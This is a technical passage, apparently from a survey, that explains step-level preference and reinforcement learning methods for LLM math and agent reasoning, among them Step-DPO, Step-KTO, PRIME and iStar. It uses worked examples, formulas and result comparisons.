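Step-DPO makes no use of the steps before or after the first error. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, also argue that it is more a way of building data than a new loss. Their method pairs a correct whole solution $y_w$ with an incorrect one $y_l$ and gives each step its own weight in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\left(\sum_{i} \alpha_i^w\, g_i^w - \sum_{i} \alpha_i^l\, g_i^l\right)\right]$$

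$$\alpha_i^w = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}, \qquad \alpha_i^l = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of step $i$, $r_i$ is the PRM's score for that step, between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how much the scores matter. The margin $m$ now compares the two whole solutions, as in plain DPO. Steps with high scores get more weight in the preferred solution, and steps with low scores get more weight in the rejected one.

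Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the faulty pens solution scores of 0.9, 0.85, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value Xu and colleagues used, the weights are 0.20, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.30. This correction is mild, since the loss still pushes down the correct "12 × £3 = £36" about two-thirds as hard as it does the last step. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, no step can get more than 1.65 times the weight of another with this $\gamma$.

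A larger $\gamma$ shifts weight toward the lowest-scoring step in each solution. Xu and colleagues compare the extreme case to Step-DPO because only that one step then counts. But the lowest-scoring step need not be the first error. With $\gamma = 10$, the final addition in the pens solution gets 73% of the weight and the faulty subtraction gets 27%.

At the other extreme, $\gamma = 0$ gives all steps equal weight. Each step in a solution of $K$ steps gets a weight of $1/K$, whereas plain DPO gives it a weight of 1. Full-Step-DPO treats this setting as plain DPO, but the $1/K$ weights make updates smaller at the same learning rate and remove the extra total weight that plain DPO gives to solutions with more steps.

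To train the PRM, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. All four steps of the pens solution would get 0, including the two correct ones. The PRM can still learn something about individual steps, because "12 × £3 = £36" also appears in many successful solutions, where its label is 1. Its score therefore estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, like the outcome reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained. Generating the PRM's data took 8.5 hours of A100 GPU time. Adding continuations from each step took much more GPU time and changed the accuracy of best-of-15 selection by only about a point.

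The trained PRM scored the solutions before preference training began. For each problem, the program took the four correct solutions with the highest average scores and the four incorrect ones with the lowest, and combined them into 16 pairs.

### SPARE with ORPO

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) uses step labels only to choose preference pairs. Given a solution and a reference solution, a language model matches each step to the relevant reference steps, explains its judgement, and labels the step +1 or −1, all in one output. On 56 manually labelled MATH solutions, Llama-3 8B Instruct labelled 76.2% of steps correctly this way, compared with 76.4% for Monte Carlo labelling. SPARE more often accepted wrong steps, while Monte Carlo labelling more often rejected correct ones.

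The labels $y_i$ of a solution's $n$ steps are then averaged into one score, and a pair qualifies only if

$$\text{answer}(y_w)\ \text{is right}, \qquad \text{answer}(y_l)\ \text{is wrong}, \qquad \bar y_w > \bar y_l, \qquad \bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

If the last two steps of the pens solution get −1, its average label is 0. A fully correct solution averages 1, so the two can form a pair. The solution that reaches £29 through two cancelling errors also averages 0, so it can't be the preferred solution in that pair, though it could be if solutions were selected by final answer alone.

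The selected pairs go into odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a loss that needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the preferred solution. $P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of a solution's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the comparison. The formula contains no step labels, so the loss treats correct and faulty steps in a rejected solution alike, as plain DPO does.

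### Step-KTO

A pair needs a preferred and a rejected option, and on hard problems the model may never produce a correct one. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, avoid this requirement by extending Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a loss for single responses marked good or bad. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. The step version starts from the log-ratio of one step:

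$$r_h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_h \mid x, s_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_h \mid x, s_{<h})}$$

$$v(s_h) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_h - z)\big) & \text{if the step is correct} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z - r_h)\big) & \text{if the step is incorrect} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda - v(s_h)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Step\text{-}KTO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}}$$

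The baseline $z$ is a KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so a step counts as an improvement only if it gains more probability than the policy's general drift from the reference. $\lambda$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}$ applies the same idea to the whole solution, with the final answer as the label.

With the same log-ratios as before, $\beta = 0.1$, both $\lambda$ values equal to 1 and $z = 0$, the correct subtraction has a loss of 0.490 and the wrong one 0.485. Each loss is computed separately, so the two steps could come from different problems.

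Step-KTO's gradient also scales differently from DPO's. If $u$ is the number inside $\sigma$, the gradient factor is $\lambda\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$, which is largest at $u = 0$ and shrinks in both directions. It is therefore small when the policy strongly contradicts the label, whereas DPO's factor approaches its maximum. This makes Step-KTO less sensitive to a badly wrong label but slower to correct a mistake that the policy strongly favours.

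The two terms of the loss can change a step's probability in opposite directions. Because the pens solution has a wrong answer, the outcome term lowers the probability of all four steps, while the step term raises the first two and lowers the subtraction. If both terms give a step equal weight, their effects roughly cancel on the correct steps and add up on the wrong one. Most of the penalty then falls on the error, as in Step-DPO, but this loss doesn't need a matching correct step.

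Lin and colleagues obtained their labels by prompting Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with the reference solution. They trained in up to three rounds, with new solutions and labels for each, and kept the labels fixed within a round.

### Advantages and reinforcement learning

A label of correct or incorrect doesn't record how much a step matters to the final answer. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measure this with the step's advantage, which is the change in the success rate when the step is added:

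$$A^\mu(s_t) = V^\mu(x, s_{1:t}) - V^\mu(x, s_{1:t-1})$$

$V^\mu$ is the success rate that Monte Carlo labels estimate when $\mu$ is the completer. The soft labels for the pens solution were 0.875, 0.75, 0.125 and 0, so steps 2 to 4 have advantages of −0.125, −0.625 and −0.125. The faulty subtraction, step 3, has the most negative advantage.

The result depends on $\mu$. Setlur and colleagues mostly used a best-of-5 version of the reference model, which succeeds if any of five continuations is right. They chose it partly because it moves most success rates close to 1, where estimates vary less. In the pens example, the success rate after the faulty subtraction rises from 0.125 to 0.49, because a model with five attempts can often recover from the error. Steps 3 and 4 now have advantages of −0.51 and −0.49, so the subtraction barely stands out from the step after it.

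Preferences based on advantages connect DPO to reinforcement learning. Suppose that the prefix and two candidate next steps, $s$ and $s'$, all come from the reference model, and that $s$ wins with probability $\sigma(A(s) - A(s'))$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the advantage in place of the reward. The formula for the best policy under DPO therefore carries over to single steps:

$$\pi^*(s \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid x, s_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

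The same policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s_t)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This is the objective of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. It trains the policy to imitate steps generated by the reference model, with much more weight on those that improve the chance of success. Setlur and colleagues proved the equivalence for advantages under any chosen $\mu$. In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) state a version that uses the reference model's own advantages.

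The effect can be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuations succeed 90% of the time after "£36 − £9 = £27" and 12.5% of the time after "£36 − £9 = £25". The reference model gives the correct step a probability of 0.5 and the incorrect step 0.2, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Under the best policy, the ratio rises to about 12 to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ and about 5,800 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$.

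The equivalence rests on several assumptions:

- **The preferences are probabilistic.** The *GPO* theorem mentions only preferences determined by the advantage, but the exponential formula needs the step with the higher advantage to win with the probability above. If it always wins, the loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap, and there is no finite optimum.
- **The advantages are exact, and the data and the policy's flexibility are unlimited.** In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate each success rate from four continuations, which gives a standard error of up to 0.25.
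- **The advantages belong to a fixed model.** In *GPO* this is the reference model. They measure how well that model would finish from each step, even after the policy has learnt to finish differently.

The last assumption matters most for an offline signal. If the reference model leaves out the delivery charge, like the completer in the earlier example, a correct subtraction has little advantage over a wrong one. The stored preferences still reflect that small advantage after the policy has learnt to add the charge. The theorem guarantees the best policy as measured by the reference model's advantages, which may not be the most accurate policy.

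Neither team's main experiments match the theorem. Setlur and colleagues cut a wrong solution off at the first step with the lowest estimated success rate and paired it with a complete correct solution, which need not share a prefix with it. Yu and colleagues call their theorem's setting a "conceptual variant" of their method. In the DPO version they tested, a program finds the step with the highest advantage and samples continuations from it to form a correct and an incorrect solution. Both solutions contain that step, so the loss has no net effect on it and acts only on what follows.

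Other methods use estimated step values more directly. *CPL* (2024) puts advantage estimates into the DPO loss because the gap between the two steps varies widely from pair to pair. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes MCTS-DPO, which searches a tree of partial solutions and pairs steps that have high estimated values with steps that have low ones. It also covers CausalFlow, which changes an AI agent's steps and checks the result to find the step that made the agent fail, then pairs that step with a corrected one.

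### What step labels added

The table compares each method with a similar one that used only final answers. All scores are percentages on MATH or on MATH-500, its 500-problem subset.

| Method | Starting model | Test | Before | Final answers only | With step information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-72B-SFT | MATH | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
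| Full-Step-DPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Full-Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 55.4 |
| SPARE with ORPO | Llama-3 8B Instruct | MATH | 21.2 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Step-KTO, round 1 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| GPO with DPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 71.6 | 82.4 | 86.8 |

The Step-DPO results date from 2024 and come from models that are now old. Each comparison used 5,000 training pairs. The 0.8-point difference for the smaller model amounts to 40 of the 5,000 test problems. Doubling the data to 10,000 pairs raised the larger model to 64.7% but left the smaller one at 55.8%. Step-DPO did less well in later tests by Xu and colleagues, where it changed MATH accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.2 points on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still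 uses Step-DPO as a baseline, and builds the Step-DPO pairs with PRM labels based on eight sampled completions per step.

Full-Step-DPO has a very large lead over plain DPO on Qwen2-7B-SFT only because plain DPO collapsed in that experiment, with the model's GSM8K score falling from 88.3% to 27.3%. Lai and colleagues had trained the same model with plain DPO on other pairs and settings without a collapse, so the lack of step labels can't alone explain the failure. Full-Step-DPO's smaller updates may also have helped it avoid a collapse. The comparison with Step-DPO is more informative, although the two methods trained on different pairs. Full-Step-DPO scored 0.3 to 3.2 points higher on MATH across the four models.

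SPARE is the cleanest test of pair selection because the versions with and without step labels used the same loss and drew on 20 sampled solutions per problem. Step labels added 0.3 points on MATH, 0.8 on GSM8K, 0.7 on a question-answering dataset and 0.9 on a spatial reasoning dataset. Rizvi and colleagues report that these improvements were statistically significant. On GSM8K, however, both versions scored below the 70.4% the model had reached before preference training.

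In the first round of the Step-KTO experiments, every method started from the same model, and Step-KTO beat KTO by 3.2 points, or 16 problems out of 500. Its lead was smaller over iterative reasoning preference optimisation (IRPO), which adds an imitation term to DPO and uses only final answers. IRPO scored 58.2%, 1.2 points below Step-KTO and 1.4 above Step-DPO. After three rounds, Step-KTO reached 63.2%, KTO 60.6% and IRPO 55.4%. With two 70-billion-parameter models, Step-KTO led KTO by only 0.6 and 1.0 points after one round.

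Lin and colleagues also measured how many of the 8-billion-parameter model's correct answers contained a faulty step, using another language model as the judge. The share fell from 27.3% to 19.9% with Step-KTO and to 21.1% with KTO, so most of the reduction was possible with KTO, which doesn't use step labels.

The largest gains came from methods that estimate a step's value by sampling and check only final answers. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues found that training on standard DPO pairs failed to improve on supervised fine-tuning, while training on their step-based pairs matched fine-tuning on eight times as much data. Yu and colleagues tested GPO on seven datasets, averaging three runs per result, and it improved on DPO in all seven by 1.1 to 6.7 points. However, the largest gains were on two 30-problem competitions, where 6.7 points is two problems. GPO also improved MATH-500 accuracy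 by 1.8 to 3.0 points when combined with each of three other preference losses.

The choice of step seems to matter in GPO. An online version that used PPO scored about 88% on MATH-500 when it restarted from the step with the highest advantage, but about 80% when it restarted from a random step, roughly the same as ordinary PPO. However, estimating the advantages made the offline data take 1.8 times as long to prepare, and the DPO baseline had no comparable extra sampling.

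## How is a step signal computed during training?

In online training, the program has to score the steps of new solutions as the policy writes them. Most online methods repeat the same cycle. The policy writes several solutions to each problem in a batch, a checker marks the final answers, and a scorer gives each step or token a reward. The program then turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy. The methods differ mainly in where the step reward comes from.

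| Method | What the policy writes | Source of the step reward | What each iteration updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen PRM | Solutions | A PRM trained beforehand | Policy |
| Monte Carlo credit | Solutions, and continuations from every prefix | Change in the policy's success rate | Policy |
| Implicit PRM | Solutions | Log-ratio of two language models | Policy and PRM |
| Probe | Solutions | A small classifier on the policy's internal states | Policy |

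When a scorer gives out rewards $r_s$ along the way, the advantage of token $t$ usually adds up all the rewards from that point on and subtracts a baseline $b$, such as the group average:

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{s-t} r_s - b$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and can make distant rewards count for less. The policy update then maximises PPO's clipped objective, which many other methods have borrowed:

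$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the copy of the policy that generated the solutions. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 20% more probable than under that copy. The program can therefore make several updates from one batch without moving the policy far from the copy that generated it.

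### A frozen PRM on new solutions

The simplest online signal comes from a previously trained PRM. In each iteration, the policy writes new solutions, the PRM scores their steps, and training updates only the policy.

Suppose the policy writes the faulty solution to the pens problem and a correct one, and the PRM gives the scores below. The advantages follow the process-supervised version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, which normalises all eight scores together.

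| Step | Score, faulty solution | Advantage | Score, correct solution | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price of twelve pens | 0.90 | −2.40 | 0.90 | +2.40 |
| 2. Discount | 0.85 | −3.00 | 0.85 | +1.80 |
| 3. Subtraction | 0.20 | −3.44 | 0.90 | +1.35 |
| 4. Delivery | 0.10 | −1.87 | 0.95 | +0.75 |

The faulty subtraction correctly gets the most negative advantage. But the first two steps are identical in both solutions, and their advantages have opposite signs because they include the scores of later steps. The opposing updates cancel for step 1 but slightly lower the probability of step 2, even though it is correct. Wang and colleagues note that such sums also accumulate the PRM's errors and let the policy exploit steps with wrongly high scores.

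In this method the solutions adapt to the policy but the scoring rule doesn't.

### Monte Carlo credit from the current policy

PPO's value model predicts the eventual reward from each prefix. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the change in that prediction over a step can serve as the step's credit. VinePPO (2024) found that value models were barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps, and it replaces their predictions with estimates from sampled completions.

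The policy first writes a solution, then writes $K$ continuations from the end of each step, as in Monte Carlo labelling. The credit for a step is how much it changes the estimated success rate. Setlur and colleagues used this advantage to build offline pairs, but here the completer is the current policy. At the final step, the solution's own result of 1 or 0 replaces the estimate. The program uses the continuations only for these estimates and trains the policy on the original solutions.

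In the pens problem, suppose that early in training the policy always gets the price of twelve pens right, works out the discount correctly 75% of the time, and subtracts correctly half the time. It always adds the delivery charge and never recovers from a mistake. Later it has learned to subtract correctly almost every time, and nothing else has changed. With exact success rates, rounded in the later case, the credits are:

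| Prefix ends with | Early success rate | Early credit | Later success rate | Later credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.375 | – | 0.75 | – |
| 12 × £3 = £36 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 25% of £36 = £9 | 0.5 | +0.125 | 1 | +0.25 |
| then £36 − £9 = £27 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| or £36 − £9 = £25 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The credit for step 2 doubles from 0.125, although its wording is the same. Early in training, a correct discount often didn't lead to the right answer because the policy got the subtraction wrong. Later, it almost always does. The credit for a correct subtraction falls to zero because the policy has nothing left to learn about subtraction. Credit for step 2 would also fall to zero once the policy had mastered discounts. If the program had stored the early advantages, the credit for step 2 would have stayed at 0.125.

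In practice the estimates are noisy. With eight continuations from each prefix, the estimate of the early credit of 0.125 has a standard error of about 0.25 and is negative 22% of the time. These errors partly average out over many solutions, but any single update is still quite noisy.

In tests with RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, VinePPO outperformed PPO and the other baselines on MATH and GSM8K, and was up to 3.0 times faster in wall-clock time. It also reached higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy, so it seems to have generalised better. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, nonetheless consider this kind of estimate too compute-intensive for large-scale online training, because it takes about ten times as many samples as sampling whole solutions alone. Both positions can hold if better credit assignment reduces the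 number of updates by a larger factor than the extra sampling slows each one down.

*TreeRPO* (2025) gets step rewards from a tree of samples. It branches solutions at intermediate steps and compares the branches in step-level groups, much as GRPO compares whole solutions. It raised the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-Math from 19.0% to 35.5% and outperformed GRPO by 2.9%.

With sampled credit, both the solutions and the scores adapt during training. The method has no scoring model that could go out of date, but it only works where a program can check the final answer.

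### Step rewards from outcome labels

A PRM can also learn during training, provided that it doesn't need new step labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get token rewards from a model that has only seen labels for final answers. They start with a language model $\pi_\phi$ that acts as the scorer, and define the reward of a whole solution as

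$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO's implicit reward has the same form, but in DPO the model in the numerator is the policy itself. Here it is a separate model. It can learn from preference pairs with the DPO loss, or from single solutions with a cross-entropy loss, where $l$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\Big[\, l \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) + (1-l) \log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\big) \Big]$$

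The probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Let $q_t$ be the running total after token $t$:

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

To see what this total means, take every way in which the reference model could finish the solution, and average $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ over them:

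$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\Big] = \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t}) \cdot \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})}$$

The reference model's probabilities for the continuation cancel. That leaves the ratio for the prefix multiplied by the sum of $\pi_\phi(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})$ over all continuations, and this sum is 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

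$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{>t} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\Big]$$

The running total is therefore a kind of average of the final reward over possible continuations, much like a Monte Carlo label, but the program doesn't have to sample any. The reward for a single token is the change in the total:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = q_t - q_{t-1} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

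and a step's reward is the sum over its tokens. Suppose the reference model gives "£36 − £9 = £25" a probability of 0.2 and the trained scorer gives it 0.05. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the step's reward is −0.069. If the correct subtraction goes from 0.5 to 0.65, its reward is +0.013.

Yuan and colleagues also proved that $q_t$ lies between the mean and the maximum of the final reward over the continuations. It approaches the mean, like a soft label, as $\beta$ grows, and the maximum, like a hard label, as $\beta$ nears zero. If half the continuations had a reward of 1 and half had 0, $q_t$ would be 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 with $\beta = 0.05$. Yuan and colleagues argue that a value between the soft and hard labels should be more accurate than either, since hard labels overestimate a step's value and soft labels can underestimate it.

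The proof doesn't show that the token rewards identify real mistakes, which depends on what the scorer has learned. The reward in the formula is the scorer's own, and the identity holds for any pair of language models, including badly trained ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises training the model to fit the total for a complete solution to its label, then using it to score prefixes. With limited data, many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit the labels equally well.

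Yuan and colleagues trained scorers based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. They then used the scorers to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions that three models had generated for MATH-500 problems. Average accuracy was 50.4% with the DPO loss and 48.4% with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 47.8% for their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd on the same data. Choosing by the Llama model's probabilities before this training gave 45.8%. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve accuracy. These tests measure only whether the scorer picks a correct solution, not whether it locates errors.

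Models trained into good scorers also became worse at solving problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of MATH-500 problems by itself, but only 25.8% after training as a scorer with the DPO loss and 28.6% with cross-entropy. This is a practical reason to keep the scorer and the policy separate.

### PRIME

PRIME, the online method that Cui and colleagues developed, updates an implicit PRM on every batch. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. At first the numerator and denominator of the log-ratio are equal, so every token has a reward of zero and the policy learns only from final answers. Each iteration then goes as follows:

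1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a rule-based checker marks the final answers. For code, the reward is the share of tests that pass.
2. The program discards problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM and the reference model each read the remaining solutions, and the program computes the token rewards from their probabilities.
4. The PRM trains on these solutions and their outcome labels with the cross-entropy loss.
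5. The program combines token rewards and outcome rewards into advantages and updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

For token $t$ of solution $i$, in a group of $K$ solutions, the advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

where $r_o$ is the outcome reward and $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ the average token reward in solution $j$. Both parts compare a solution with the others in its group. The second part is the same for every token, and the first part is what lets two tokens in one solution get different credit.

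The token rewards come from the PRM as it was before step 4, so they are one update behind. Cui and colleagues also tried rescoring the solutions after the PRM update. The PRM became more accurate on those solutions, whose labels it had just been trained on, but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

To test whether updating the PRM matters, Cui and colleagues trained a separate PRM in advance on 500,000 additional examples and used it both frozen and with updates. They measured how often each PRM scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. The frozen PRM started with high accuracy but gradually got worse as the policy changed, while the updated PRMs improved. The policy also did better when the PRM trained in advance was updated than when it was frozen. The best policy came from a PRM that started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with no advance training. They suggest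 that this PRM fits the policy's own solutions better because it was trained only on them.

The accuracy measure uses the reward of the whole solution, so it shows that the updated PRM stayed better at recognising correct answers. It doesn't show that the PRM correctly identified the step where a solution went wrong.

The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-Math and tested it on seven maths and coding benchmarks. Its average score was 28.8% before reinforcement learning. The table shows its average after 240 updates with each of four algorithms. RLOO compares each solution's reward with the average reward of the others in the group, while REINFORCE uses the reward without a comparison.

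| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME also matched the training reward of the outcome-only run with 40% as many updates, and after 592 updates its average reached 43.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy after 240 updates was 78.2% with PRIME and 73.2% without it. The improvement with GRPO is less convincing, since more than half of it comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. All these comparisons use the same number of updates, but a PRIME update takes more computation because it trains a second model.

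How the algorithm uses the PRM also matters. Cui and colleagues found that the PRM's running totals worked better as a source of reward than as a baseline. When the totals replaced PPO's value model as the baseline, the average was only 36.6%.

In PRIME, both the solutions and their scores change during training. Only the outcome checker and, in the default version, the reference model stay fixed. Using the latest policy as the reference instead gave similar training rewards.

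### Agents that act over many turns

An agent works through a task by taking actions and observing the results. On a shopping site, it might search for pens, open a product page, choose a pack of twelve and buy it. A step is one turn, made up of the agent's reasoning and its action. The agent may only find out at the end whether it bought the right thing.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the implicit PRM to such tasks with a method named iStar. In each iteration the policy attempts the same task several times, and an outcome checker or a reward model divides the attempts into better and worse ones. The PRM trains on pairs of complete attempts with the DPO loss. If $h_t$ stands for the task and everything the agent has observed so far, the reward for an action $a_t$ is

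$$r_\phi(a_t) = \beta \big[\log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the latest copy of the policy, so both terms change during training. An action gets a positive reward if the PRM considers it more probable than the policy does. The program normalises these rewards over all actions in the group and adds them, with a weight $\alpha$, to an advantage for the whole attempt:

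$$A(a_t) = A^{\mathrm{episode}} + \alpha\, A^{\mathrm{step}}(a_t)$$

PRIME's cross-entropy loss needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. iStar needs only a ranking, so it also works for conversations that a judge scores from 0 to 10.

On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 86.5% of tasks with iStar and RLOO, compared with 81.5% with PRIME and 77.4% with RLOO alone, averaged over three runs each. In VisualSokoban, a puzzle game where the agent pushes boxes onto targets, iStar raised the success rate of a related vision model from 86.3% to 91.7%. Its lead on WebShop over GiGPO, which compares actions taken in identical situations, was 2.4 points and within the variation between runs. GiGPO does not apply to open conversation, where identical situations are rare. In difficult social scenarios of that kind, scores out of 10 rose from 7.92 with GRPO to 8.06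 in one comparison and from 6.68 to 7.16 in another. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues describe them as 14% and 48%.

Rewarding whole turns seems to work better than rewarding individual tokens. In a single-run comparison on WebShop, iStar reached 89.1% with one reward per turn and 82.0% with one per token. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise that builds up when thousands of tokens each have their own reward. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) applies turn-level implicit rewards to dialogues with users, and cites a theoretical analysis in which token-level implicit rewards fit the training data but often generalised poorly.

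### Probes on the policy's internal states

As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers for each token, known as hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them, such as whether the current step is correct. Because the policy has already computed the states, a probe adds almost no compute to generating a solution. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) developed a probe to supply step rewards for GRPO when training agents. They trained it once on labelled steps and then applied it to new attempts.

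One study found that probes on hidden states can fail after an earlier mistake. It compared wrong steps that continue smoothly from an error with correct steps that contradict it. In the pens problem, "£25 + £2 = £27" would be the smooth continuation after the faulty subtraction, and "£36 − £9 is actually £27" would be the repair. The probes ranked the repair higher no more often than chance, and sometimes less often. They seem to measure whether a step fits what came before it, so a policy trained on such a reward would learn not to correct itself.

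Probes on attention patterns, which record how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text, did much better on this test but worse when the earlier steps were all correct. PAIR therefore passes the hidden-state probe's score to a second small model, which uses attention patterns to correct it. Kim and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a random correct step scores higher than a random incorrect one. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that require software tools, PAIR had an AUROC of 0.813 with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.765 for a probe on the last token's hidden state.

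In PAIR, the solutions adapt during training, but the probe's parameters stay fixed. The probe's scores can still drift, because training the policy changes the hidden states that the probe takes as input. The same text may therefore get different scores at different points in training, which would not happen with a frozen PRM.

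## What does each approach cost in tokens, time and memory?

A developer collects offline step labels once and can use them in any number of training runs, whereas an online signal takes compute in every run. Which approach takes less compute overall therefore depends largely on how many runs share a set of labels before it needs replacing. Token counts are only a rough measure of compute, because a generated token takes much less GPU time than a token in a training update. The methods also differ in how much memory they need and how long their GPUs sit idle.

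### How the number of labels grows

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared how many annotations each kind of supervision needs. With $N$ problems, $n$ solutions per problem and $m$ steps per solution, the number of step labels grows as $O(Nnm)$ and the number of outcome labels as $O(Nn)$. For GSM8K, they sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,473 problems, and the solutions averaged 4.5 steps. Step supervision needed 2,619,923 annotations. Outcome supervision needed 7,473, a ratio of 350 to 1, because a program can mark all 100 solutions to a problem using one known answer. The ratio was 4 to 1 in Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because many different solutions are right and each one needs its own check.

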